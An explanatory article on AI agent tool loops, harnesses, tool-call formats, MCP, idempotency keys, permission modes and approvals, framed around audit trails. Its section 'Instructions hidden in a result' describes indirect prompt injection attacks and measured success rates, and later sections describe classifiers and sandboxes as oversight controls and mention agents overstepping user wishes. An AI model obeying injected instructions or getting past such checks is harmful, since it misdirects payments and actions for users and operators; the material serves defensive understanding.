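# How AI agents act through a loop of requests, execution and results, and how the loop produces an audit trail

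## What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person or an organisation, and that acts on other systems to do so, such as by searching files, sending messages, editing code or paying out money. The language model takes in text and produces text. A program around it, which engineers call the harness, sends the model its text, carries out the actions that the model's output requests and feeds back the results, often many times before the task ends. The harness can also record each request and result as it goes. These records make up an audit trail if they are good enough for operators, auditors and investigators to establish what the agent did and on whose authority.

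Definitions of "agent" vary. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on the definition that a large language model (LLM) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Weeks later, Willison (2025) passed on a vaguer definition from an OpenAI press pack, which describes an agent as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user but doesn't specify how. Anyone who wants to trace an agent's action has to know the agent's parts, which Willison lists in his definition.

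The terms for an agent's parts are hardly more settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models and software, began when an employee could not get a consistent explanation of "harness" and "scaffold" at a research conference. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. For studying records, it is best to use "harness" in the broad sense of all the code that runs between model calls, because any part of that code may hold a piece of the record.

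### The model

A language model continues a text. Given "the cat sat on the", it will almost certainly add "mat" (Willison, *How coding agents work*). Software first converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. The model computes more tokens, and software converts these back into text. Chat products work the same way. The program gives the model the script of a conversation, ending where the assistant's reply should begin, and the model continues it.

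A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Willison explains that the surrounding software stores the messages in a conversation and sends the whole exchange again each time. A programmer who types "use the requests library instead" gets a sensible answer only because the new prompt (the text that goes into the model) also contains the earlier question and code. Since the text behind each output existed outside the model, a program could have saved it for anyone who later has to reconstruct events.

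A model on its own cannot read a file or send a payment, because its output is text and nothing connects that text to a disk or a bank. If a user asks it for a refund, it may well write "I have refunded the 40 dollars", but no money moves. Anthropic's *How tool use works* likewise explains that a model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can do it. Even in a working agent, what the model says it did may not match what happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, while the actual outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

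### The harness and its tools

A tool is a function, a piece of ordinary software that does a particular job. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, lists issuing refunds for a lost order among its examples. The harness offers a tool to the model by giving the tool's name, its purpose and the parameters it needs. The model receives only this description and, as Anthropic notes, never the code behind an operator's tool.

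To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format that software can read. The harness reads the call, runs the function and sends back a tool result, which may be data, a confirmation or an error. One cycle consists of one model call, the execution of the tool calls it contains and the return of their results.

A turn is everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. That message may be a question rather than a report of success.

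The operator's own code usually runs the tools, but Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers. One request from an operator's program can set off several searches there before any response comes back. The response shows what ran and what it returned. In such cases the harness, in the broad sense, includes code run by both the operator and Anthropic.

### A refund in two cycles

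An online shop's support agent might have two tools. One looks up an order by its number, and the other issues a refund, given an order number and an amount. A user writes, "Please refund 40 dollars on order 1042."

The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call that names the look-up tool and the order number 1042. The model call then ends, and the model does nothing further on this task until the harness calls it again. The harness reads the tool call, queries the order database and gets back an entry showing that order 1042 was paid, came to 40 dollars and has not been refunded so far. It then adds the tool call and this entry to the prompt, which completes the first cycle.

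In the second cycle, the harness sends the longer text to the model, which outputs a call to the refund tool with order number 1042 and the amount 40. The harness passes the instruction to the shop's payment system, which issues the refund and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the call and the confirmation to the text and sends it to the model again. This time the model outputs no tool call, only a short message that the refund has gone through. The harness shows the message to the user and stops. The turn took three model calls and two tool executions, and money moved only when the shop's code sent an instruction to the payment system.

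The look-up result can change what the model does next. If the entry had shown an earlier refund, the next prompt would have included that fact, and a competent model would probably have written a message to the user instead of requesting a second refund. This isn't guaranteed, because the loop adds the result to the prompt but doesn't ensure that the next output is consistent with it.

The shop's engineers also decide how much of a request comes from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the user has picked the order from a menu, the refund tool should not ask the model for an order number, because the code can supply it. The number 1042 on the refund would then come from the harness, and a wrong number would point to a fault in the shop's software rather than in the model's output. The entry in the payment system could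 look the same whether the model or the harness supplied the number.

A tester has to check more than the closing message to find out whether such an agent works. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent checks that the final state includes a refund with the status "processed". It also checks the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, issued a refund of no more than 100 and sent a confirmation.

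### Where the design came from

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early form of this loop, in which OpenAI researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the program gave the model a written summary of the question, the current page and some other details. Each step started from a fresh context, so this summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. The model had to reply with a command from a short list: search, follow a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll, go back or finish. The program ignored any other output but still counted it towards the maximum number of actions. A model with only general training does not know this format, so the researchers recorded people using the browser and trained the model on the recordings, about 6,000 demonstrations in all.

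Human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. Two observations in the paper's discussion matter more for the history of record-keeping. Nakano and colleagues noted that a reader could inspect the entire browsing process, which made it much easier to see how the system composed an answer than with GPT-3 alone. They also noted that the model could affect the outside world only by sending queries to the Bing search engine and following existing links. It could not edit a Wikipedia page and then cite it, because the surrounding program determined what the model could do and gave it no command for editing.

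A year later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning to the loop by having a model write out thoughts between its actions, so that a run became a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. The paper expands the set of actions an agent can choose from, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An item from L is a thought, which has no effect on the outside environment and returns no observation. It only adds to the text the model uses to produce later outputs. *ReAct* mostly used prompting rather than training, with one to six worked examples in the prompt for PaLM-540B, a Google model.

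The gains on question answering were modest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, the model got 27.4 percent right with thoughts and actions, 25.7 percent with actions alone and 29.4 percent with reasoning alone. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim, the combination did best, with 60.9 percent, against 58.9 for actions alone and 56.3 for reasoning alone. In a sample of HotpotQA runs that Yao and colleagues read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the failures with reasoning alone and none of those with the combination. Faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, accounted for 47 percent of the combination's failures and 16 percent of those with reasoning alone.

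ReAct's largest reported gain came in ALFWorld, a text game, where it scored 34 percentage points higher than systems trained by imitation or trial and error. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the gain came from combining reasoning with action. Its experiments found that performance in tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and not on the interleaving of reasoning with action or the content of the reasoning. Even small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, disrupted the method. This is a serious objection to the claim that written thoughts improve planning, but it doesn't affect the loop of action and observation, which a record of actions depends on.

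OpenAI turned the pattern into a product feature in June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 further trained to detect when a request needed a function and to output arguments that fit the function's description. Developers could now describe their own functions and no longer had to teach a command format through demonstrations or examples. Willison, in *OpenAI*, called the feature effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. OpenAI's announcement also warned that text in a tool's output could instruct a model to perform actions that nobody intended. It recommended that developers use only trusted tools and ask the user to confirm any step with real-world impact, such as a purchase, before the step is taken.

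Each connection between a model and a data source still needed its own custom code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) proposed replacing this code with a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The owner of a system provides a small program called a server, and any AI application that follows the protocol can connect to the system through it. According to McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP has since become the standard way to link agents to outside tools. With MCP, the shop in the refund example would not have to write its own refund tool. A payment company could offer one, and that company would then run the code that carries out the refund.

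### What reaches the surrounding code

In all these designs, another program turns the model's text into an effect, so every effect an agent has on the world passes through code that can log it. In the refund example, the harness handles the order number, the amount and the payment system's confirmation, and can store them all with the time.

The engineers who write the harness decide whether it records each tool call, and how much an entry reveals depends on the tool. The entry for a refund call shows in full what the call is for. The shell tool in Codex, as Bolin describes it, runs a command on the user's computer and returns the output, and one command can start a program that changes hundreds of files. The harness then has the command and the program's printed output, but a list of the changed files has to come from somewhere else. If a tool runs on the model provider's servers or behind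 another company's MCP server, part of the record may be stored there too.

The harness does not receive the reason for a request. A call to refund 40 dollars on order 1042 looks the same whether the model based it on the user's message, the price in the database or a stray sentence in the order's notes. Many current models write out reasoning before they request an action, and a harness can store as much of it as the provider releases. In Bolin's example, Codex receives a summary and an encrypted version. But the model produced that reasoning too, and we need separate evidence to show that it describes what led to the refund.

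## How the model requests an action and receives its result

A cycle begins when the harness sends a request to the model provider. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the request is a block of JSON, a text format that stores data as names paired with values. Its main fields hold the agent's standing instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, including all earlier tool calls and results. The provider's server builds the prompt from these fields, adds its own system message and sets the order of the opening parts. The harness can save exactly what it sent, but the text the model received is slightly different.

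Each message in the conversation has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. OpenAI ranks the roles, from most weight to least, as system, developer, user and assistant. The shop in the refund example would put its returns policy in a developer message and the customer's request in a user message, so the policy should prevail if the two conflict. Models learn to follow this ranking in training, and no code enforces it.

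The shop might define its refund tool like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a paid order, in US dollars.",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
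}
```

The part under "parameters" is a schema, a formal description of a valid set of arguments. This one requires an order number as text and an amount as a number, and permits no other arguments. OpenAI says its server inserts the tool definitions into the system message "in a syntax the model has been trained on". These definitions take up space in the context, and the operator pays for them as input. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a short list.

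### From tokens to a tool call

The model requests an action in its ordinary output, producing a tool call one token at a time, just as it produces a sentence. In Willison's minimal weather agent, the prompt includes an instruction to end the output with a function call between two tags if weather data is needed. The harness searches the output for the tags, runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt between another pair of tags.

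Anthropic's early interface worked in almost the same way. *Legacy tool use* told developers to register the closing tag as a stop sequence, a string that makes the server halt generation. Without it, the model could have gone on to write a plausible result itself, since a result naturally follows a call.

Providers now do this parsing on their own servers and pass each call to the harness as a labelled item. In the item types that Bolin describes for Codex, the refund call and its result would look like this:

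```json
[
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"1042\",\"amount\":40}",
    "call_id": "call_7f3a"
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_7f3a",
    "output": "{\"status\":\"processed\",\"refund_id\":\"R-5518\"}"
  }
]
```

The arguments arrive as a JSON-encoded string, so the harness has to parse them before using them. The shared call_id pairs the result with the call. Both items go into the input of the next model call, along with any reasoning item that came with the request.

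The call_id identifies the tool call in the exchange between the model provider and the harness, while the payment system identifies the refund by its own number, R-5518. An investigator can match the two records here because the tool included the refund number in its output. OpenAI lets the developer choose the format of that output, so the tool could have returned only "done", without the refund number.

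Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the same exchange with different names and a few differences in structure.

| Part of the exchange | OpenAI's format | Anthropic's format |
|---|---|---|
| Request | function_call item | tool_use block |
| Arguments | JSON inside a string | JSON object, under "input" |
| Identifier | call_id on both items | id on the request, tool_use_id on the result |
| Result | function_call_output item | tool_result block in a message with the user role |
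| Failure | Error text in the output | Error text, with is_error set to true |

A program that collects records from agents on both providers has to translate between these formats. The error flag is the easiest to lose because OpenAI's result has no matching field.

### What a schema guarantees

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and software picks one. In constrained decoding, the software first rules out all tokens that would break the required format. For example, when the refund call reaches the value of "amount", the software cannot pick a token that begins a word, however probable the model made it.

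OpenAI's strict mode guarantees that a call fits its schema. Without it, the model follows the schema on a best-effort basis. Strict mode accepts only schemas that require every field and forbid extra ones. If a developer omits the setting and the server can't convert the schema, OpenAI's newer interface falls back to best effort and returns "strict: false" in the response. Its older interface uses best effort unless the developer turns strict mode on. An engineer who relies on the guarantee should therefore check that strict mode is on.

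A harness can also check a call after the model produces it. *Agent Loop*, documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a harness that validates each request against the tool's schema and looks the tool up in a registry before running it. These checks catch malformed calls from models that run without constrained decoding.

Neither method can verify that the arguments are correct. A call to refund 400 dollars on order 1024 fits the schema even if the correct refund is 40 dollars. If the payment system counts in cents and the tool's description omits this, a call with the number 40 is also valid, but the customer gets 40 cents.

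A narrower schema can prevent some of these errors. OpenAI recommends lists of permitted values and structures that cannot express an invalid state. Its example of a poor design is a light switch with separate "on" and "off" settings, because a model could set both to true. The shop could list the customer's own order numbers as the only permitted values. The model could then no longer request a refund on a stranger's order, though it could still pick the wrong one of the customer's orders.

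### Several calls, errors and the end of a turn

One response can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that allows for this. If a customer asked about orders 1042 and 1043, the model could request both look-ups at once, and the identifiers would show which result belonged to which call.

The model writes all the calls in a response before it receives any of their results. If the look-up and the refund for order 1042 were in the same response, the refund could not have depended on what the look-up found, even if the log lists the look-up first. Developers can prevent this by turning parallel calls off, which limits each response to one call. OpenAI recommends this for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025 that sometimes calls the same tool more than once in a response. A repeated call to a refund tool could pay the customer twice.

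A failed tool call still has to return a result. Strands Agents sends the failure back to the model instead of letting it crash the loop, which gives the model a chance to recover. If a call lacks a required parameter, the harness can return an error that names the missing parameter. Anthropic reports that its model Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

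Retrying a look-up is harmless, but retrying a payment is risky. If a refund call returns an error such as "connection lost", the refund may or may not have gone through, and a model that tries again may issue a second one. The tool's error message should therefore make clear whether a retry is safe.

A response without a tool call ends the turn, even if its text describes an action. If the model writes "I'll issue the refund now" but adds no call, the loop stops and the customer waits for a refund that the agent hasn't issued.

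Responses can also end for reasons unrelated to the task. Anthropic's format includes a stop_reason, which is "tool_use" when the model has requested a tool. Strands Agents lists others, including an outside cancellation, a safety filter and the limit on response length. Reaching the length limit ends the loop with an error because the model can't continue from a partial response. A reader of the record needs both the stop reason and the last message to tell a finished turn from an interrupted one.

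Developers can also override the model's choice. OpenAI's tool_choice setting can forbid tool calls, require at least one, or force a call to a particular function. If the shop had forced a call to the refund tool, the recorded call would not be evidence that the model had chosen a refund over a reply.

### Tools from outside the operator's code

With MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside systems, the harness fetches tool definitions from each connected server and copies them into its request to the model provider. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness forwards the tool's name and arguments to the server in a tools/call message. The server's reply becomes the tool result. The model outputs the same kind of call whether the shop or a payment company wrote the refund tool.

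The July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads include repeated installations by automated systems, so they are a poor measure of the number of users.

The July version made every request self-contained, so each one carries the protocol version and the identity of the program that sent it. When a request travels over the web, the tool's name also appears in a header, so a company's gateway can refuse the call without opening the rest of the message. Servers no longer keep a session for each connection. A server that manages a shopping basket, for example, returns a basket number, which the model has to pass back as an argument in later calls. A reader can follow the number in the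 transcript, but the model may pass the wrong one.

Tools from several companies can also be hard to tell apart. The Model Context Protocol requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and a log entry with that name may not show whose code ran. The protocol's documentation recommends adding a prefix that identifies the server. Codex does this in Bolin's example of a weather tool, whose full name includes "mcp" and "weather".

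A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. An investigator reviewing a refund request therefore needs the tool definitions that were in effect when the model made that request.

Sometimes one tool call leads to two requests. A payment server may respond to a refund request by requiring more input, such as the user's confirmation. The harness collects that input and sends the call again under a new message identifier. The server's log then shows two requests where the transcript shows one call, so an investigator could mistake one attempted refund for two.

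### Where the exchange breaks

Some malformed calls never reach the tool, because the harness can't parse the arguments or finds that they don't fit the schema. Others name a tool that doesn't exist. Sample code in OpenAI's guide raises an error in that case, which stops the program unless the developer catches it. Another sample in the guide acts only on the one name it recognises, so a call to an unknown tool would get no result.

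*OpenAI Functions Calling*, a developer's personal notes, reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the next request to the model if any call lacks a result or if an identifier doesn't match. BuzzAI, a third-party guide, describes the same behaviour for Anthropic's interface. Both are weak sources, but Anthropic's own documentation confirms that its interface is strict about the form of results and rejects a message that puts ordinary text before them.

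Such checks can't detect swapped results. If the harness looks up orders 1042 and 1043 in parallel and attaches each result to the other's call_id, the provider accepts the request because both identifiers are valid, and the model may go on to refund the wrong order. The fault would be in the shop's code, but the transcript would seem to show the model misreading its data. Including the order number in each result would expose the mistake.

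The Model Context Protocol reports errors in two ways, depending on whether the model can probably fix them. A date in the wrong format or a value out of range comes back as a tool result, which the harness should pass to the model. A fault in the structure of the request comes back as a protocol error, which the harness may pass on, though the model is less likely to recover from it.

### Instructions hidden in a result

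A tool result reaches the model as text, just as the user's request does. Someone who can write to a source the agent reads can therefore place an instruction there, hoping the model will follow it. Security researchers call this risk indirect prompt injection, and OpenAI warned of it in 2023. In the refund example, the order look-up might return a delivery note in which a customer typed an instruction to the agent at checkout.

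*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the problem to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data. Conventional secure systems separate the two by design. Role labels, delimiters and written warnings help a language model tell them apart, but according to the survey, none of these is a hard security boundary. Schemas and identifiers don't prevent the problem either, because a refund call caused by an injection can be well formed.

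*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent measurements, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final message to the user. A program checked the action, and a separate judge scored the message.

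Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82 percent, compared with 3.13 percent for screen-operating agents and 2.51 percent for coding agents. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

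These rates do not measure how likely an attack on a real shop is to work. Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But the researchers divided successes by all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Most of the models also ran without their reasoning mode. The ranking of models is probably more informative than the rates, since most models faced a similar number of participants, who did not know which model they were attacking.

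Some later models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77 percent of those hidden in content that an agent processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

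Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injection is not enough. They recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling which actions it takes. For example, the shop's harness could let the refund tool refund only the order the customer selected, and no more than the customer paid.

Other defences filter suspicious text out of results or mark which parts of the prompt are data and which are instructions. Test scores can overstate how well these defences work, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Asokan, 2026) reports that defences with near-zero failure rates on fixed tests have collapsed under such attacks. The paper instead proposes training a model to check, after each tool result, whether its next action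 serves the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded 2.92 percent of the time on average against one model and 3.75 percent against another. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark built around adaptive attacks, found that some defences still gave protection, especially system-level ones.

Restricting tools is a much weaker defence when the attacker leaves the task alone and falsifies a fact the task depends on. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 test cases of attacks that tamper with a decision within the user's own task. Limiting which tools the agent could use reduced the attacks' success rate only from 17.0 to 15.4 percent, because the attacks generally relied on tools the task already needed. For example, if text in the order record falsely stated that an earlier refund had failed, the agent could issue a second refund with the right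 tool and order number and a valid amount.

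## How the harness checks and executes a request

The harness has parsed the call to refund 40 dollars on order 1042, but no money has moved yet. The call fits the schema, but it may still be a mistake or come from an injected instruction. The harness has to decide whether to run it, keep the execution within limits and return a result to the model.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for managing agents, sets out a standard order for these steps. The harness validates the arguments, then checks the call against policy, against risks such as sensitive data leaving the company, and against limits on cost and frequency. It runs the tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the action can reach. It then checks the output and logs the call with a code for the reason for the decision. Faster checks usually come first. The pipeline in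 *Governed MCP* (2026) rejects calls with unknown tool names or missing fields in its first step, so these calls never reach the slower step that uses a model.

### Allow, deny or ask

A policy check can allow a call, deny it or refer it to a person. The shop might allow refunds of up to 100 dollars, refer larger ones to an employee and deny any refund above the price paid.

A list of permitted tools cannot express this policy, because the decision depends on the arguments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program run. Setting the number to zero shuts the program down, but that call uses the same tool name as a routine one. The design therefore puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. For each call, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session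 details to a separate policy engine.

Many harnesses check less than this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools the model could use, but by default none checked the argument values of each call.

Operators often put such rules in the prompt instead, for example "never refund more than the customer paid". According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while prompt instructions only shape what the model tries to do. In one set of instruction files that Shah and Kathrotia discuss, 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. An investigator who finds a refund limit in the prompt therefore can't assume that the harness enforced it.

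### Running the tool

If the policy allows the refund, the harness runs the refund function and waits for the payment system's reply.

A coding agent more often runs a shell command. The shell tool in Bolin's account of Codex accepts a command, a working directory and a timeout in milliseconds, so the model can propose its own time limit. The harness collects the text the program prints and its exit status, a number the program returns when it ends. Zero conventionally means success, but each program's author decides what counts as success. A badly written refund script could print "payment declined" and still return zero, so the harness should keep both the output and the status.

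The harness may also edit a tool's output before the model receives it. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* can strip markup that attackers use to hide instructions, limit the size of a result and label its source. An investigator then needs both the original output, to see what the tool returned, and the edited version, to see what the model received.

### How a lost reply can pay a refund twice

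Suppose the payment system pays the customer 40 dollars, but the connection fails before its reply reaches the harness. The harness times out and returns the same error to the model as it would if the payment system had never received the instruction. If the harness or the model then tries again, the payment system may treat the retry as a new instruction and pay another 40 dollars.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repeat a request when they can't be sure of the outcome. It tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of runs. The rate was 58 percent after a lost confirmation, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result and 24 percent after a restart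 or a handover to another agent. Every run included an uncertain outcome, so these figures don't measure how often real shops pay twice. But they suggest that a shop can't rely on the model to avoid repeating a request.

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller attaches to an instruction so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. The payment system stores the key with the result of the first refund. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result without issuing a second refund.

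The key has to stay the same across retries. Harness code that resends an instruction can reuse the key, but when the model retries, it produces a new tool call with a new call_id. If the harness derives the key from the call_id, the payment system will treat the retry as a new refund. But if the key is made only from the order number and amount, a customer owed two separate refunds of 20 dollars on one order would receive only one.

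Xu and colleagues tie the key to the user's confirmation instead. Their system, CapLease, keeps a ledger outside the prompt, with one record for each combination of an action and a confirmation. The record includes the number of times the action may run. For each permitted execution, the system computes a key:

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

Here H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short fingerprint, ν identifies the record, j identifies the permitted execution, and ‖ joins the parts. The refund then goes through these steps:

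1. The ledger marks the execution as prepared, before anything goes to the payment system.
2. The harness sends the refund instruction with the key k.
3. If no reply arrives, the harness finds the prepared entry and sends the same instruction with the same key.
4. The payment system returns the result of the first refund, and the ledger marks the execution as committed.

If the model requests the refund again under the same confirmation, the ledger returns the existing record, so one approval can't produce two refunds. Systems that issue a single-use pass for each approved call lack this protection. In the tests, such a system rejected a used pass but issued a new one for every repeated request.

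Xu and colleagues also ran 12,000 schedules in which they killed and restarted the process at different points. Duplicate effects occurred only when the receiving service ignored the key, so the shop can't rule them out with its own code alone. The ledger must also recognise equivalent calls, such as those that write the same amount as "40" and "40.00". In a separate test, 13.9 percent of equivalent calls were treated as different. Adding matching rules for each tool cut this to 0.9 percent.

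### Permission modes, hooks and sandboxes in two coding agents

Claude Code combines several kinds of check. A permission mode sets how much the agent may do without asking. Users can add rules that deny, allow or ask about particular tools and commands. Operators can also write hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop, such as just before or just after a tool. Anthropic gives the order of evaluation for its agent-building kit, which uses the same kinds of check:

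1. Hooks, which can allow or deny the call, ask the user or pass the call on.
2. Deny rules.
3. Ask rules.
4. The permission mode.
5. Allow rules.
6. A function called canUseTool, in which the developer's own code decides.

The order of the steps affects where a developer can safely put a limit. In bypassPermissions mode, the kit approves any call that the first three steps have let through, so the call never reaches canUseTool. If a shop had put its refund limit in that function, the limit would not apply, although the kit prints a warning. Deny rules still apply, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, and so do hooks, according to Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*. *SDK Permissions* is from an older version of the documentation and lists allow rules third, so anyone reading an old log should check which order applied at the time.

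Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, handles most approvals. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. The configuration value for manual review of every action is still "default", so in a log that value means manual review, not the product's current default.

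According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't argue for its own action, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. Without those results, if a customer asked such an agent to "refund my last order", the classifier could not tell whether the agent got the order number 1042 from a look-up or made it up.

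When the classifier blocks a call, the harness returns the denial and its reason to the model as a tool result. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask. A separate check screens tool results after execution and adds a warning to the context if it detects a likely injection.

Codex relies on a sandbox and an approval mode. Bolin explains that the harness places a message about them near the start of the prompt. This message describes the sandbox's file permissions and network access, gives instructions on when to ask the user about a shell command, and lists the folders Codex may write to. If the user changes the sandbox or approval mode during a conversation, Codex adds a new message and leaves the old one in place. The transcript therefore shows which settings the model had received before each request.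 The operating system's records would be better evidence of what the sandbox enforced.

According to OpenAI, this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Other tools, such as those from MCP servers, must enforce their own limits. If the shop connected Codex to a payment company's refund tool, a sandbox with no network access would not prevent a refund, because the payment company's server would carry it out. The payment company would have to limit the amount, or the shop would have to check each call before forwarding it.

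Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability has to be configured and that anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. A refund agent needs access to the payment system, so a sandbox that lets it do its normal work also lets it refund the wrong order.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much the mode matters. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03 percent of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83 percent in Auto-review mode. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even with permissions bypassed, attacks on them succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so most of that resistance came from the models. The testers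 used their own browser connection and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

### What an approval is worth as evidence

When a policy refers a call to a person, the harness pauses and displays the request. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a checking layer that shows the reviewer the tool's name, its full arguments and any risk signals, with buttons to allow or block the call. For the refund, the reviewer would see "issue_refund", order 1042 and 40 dollars. The reviewer could spot an unusually large amount from those details, but would also need the customer's message and the order entry to tell whether 1042 is the right order.

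People approve nearly all such requests. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent for Claude Code in its earlier post on auto mode, and 97 percent in August 2026. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring their attention requires knowing which requests they should have refused.

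Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. During a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than they would have had with their own code. The classifier did worse on real cases, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes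 changes to production systems.

A logged approval is weak evidence that someone considered the action. The testers approved about 86 percent of dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97 percent of all requests. If the two groups behave alike, an approval barely changes the odds that a command was dangerous. A refusal is better evidence that someone read the request.

The log should at least identify who or what gave the approval. An entry that reads only "allowed" could refer to a person's click, a rule from months earlier, a classifier's decision or a mode that asks nobody. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed, and that 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Recording the time between the prompt and the click would also help, because a reviewer who answers in half a second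 can't have checked an order. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program and found that the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps.

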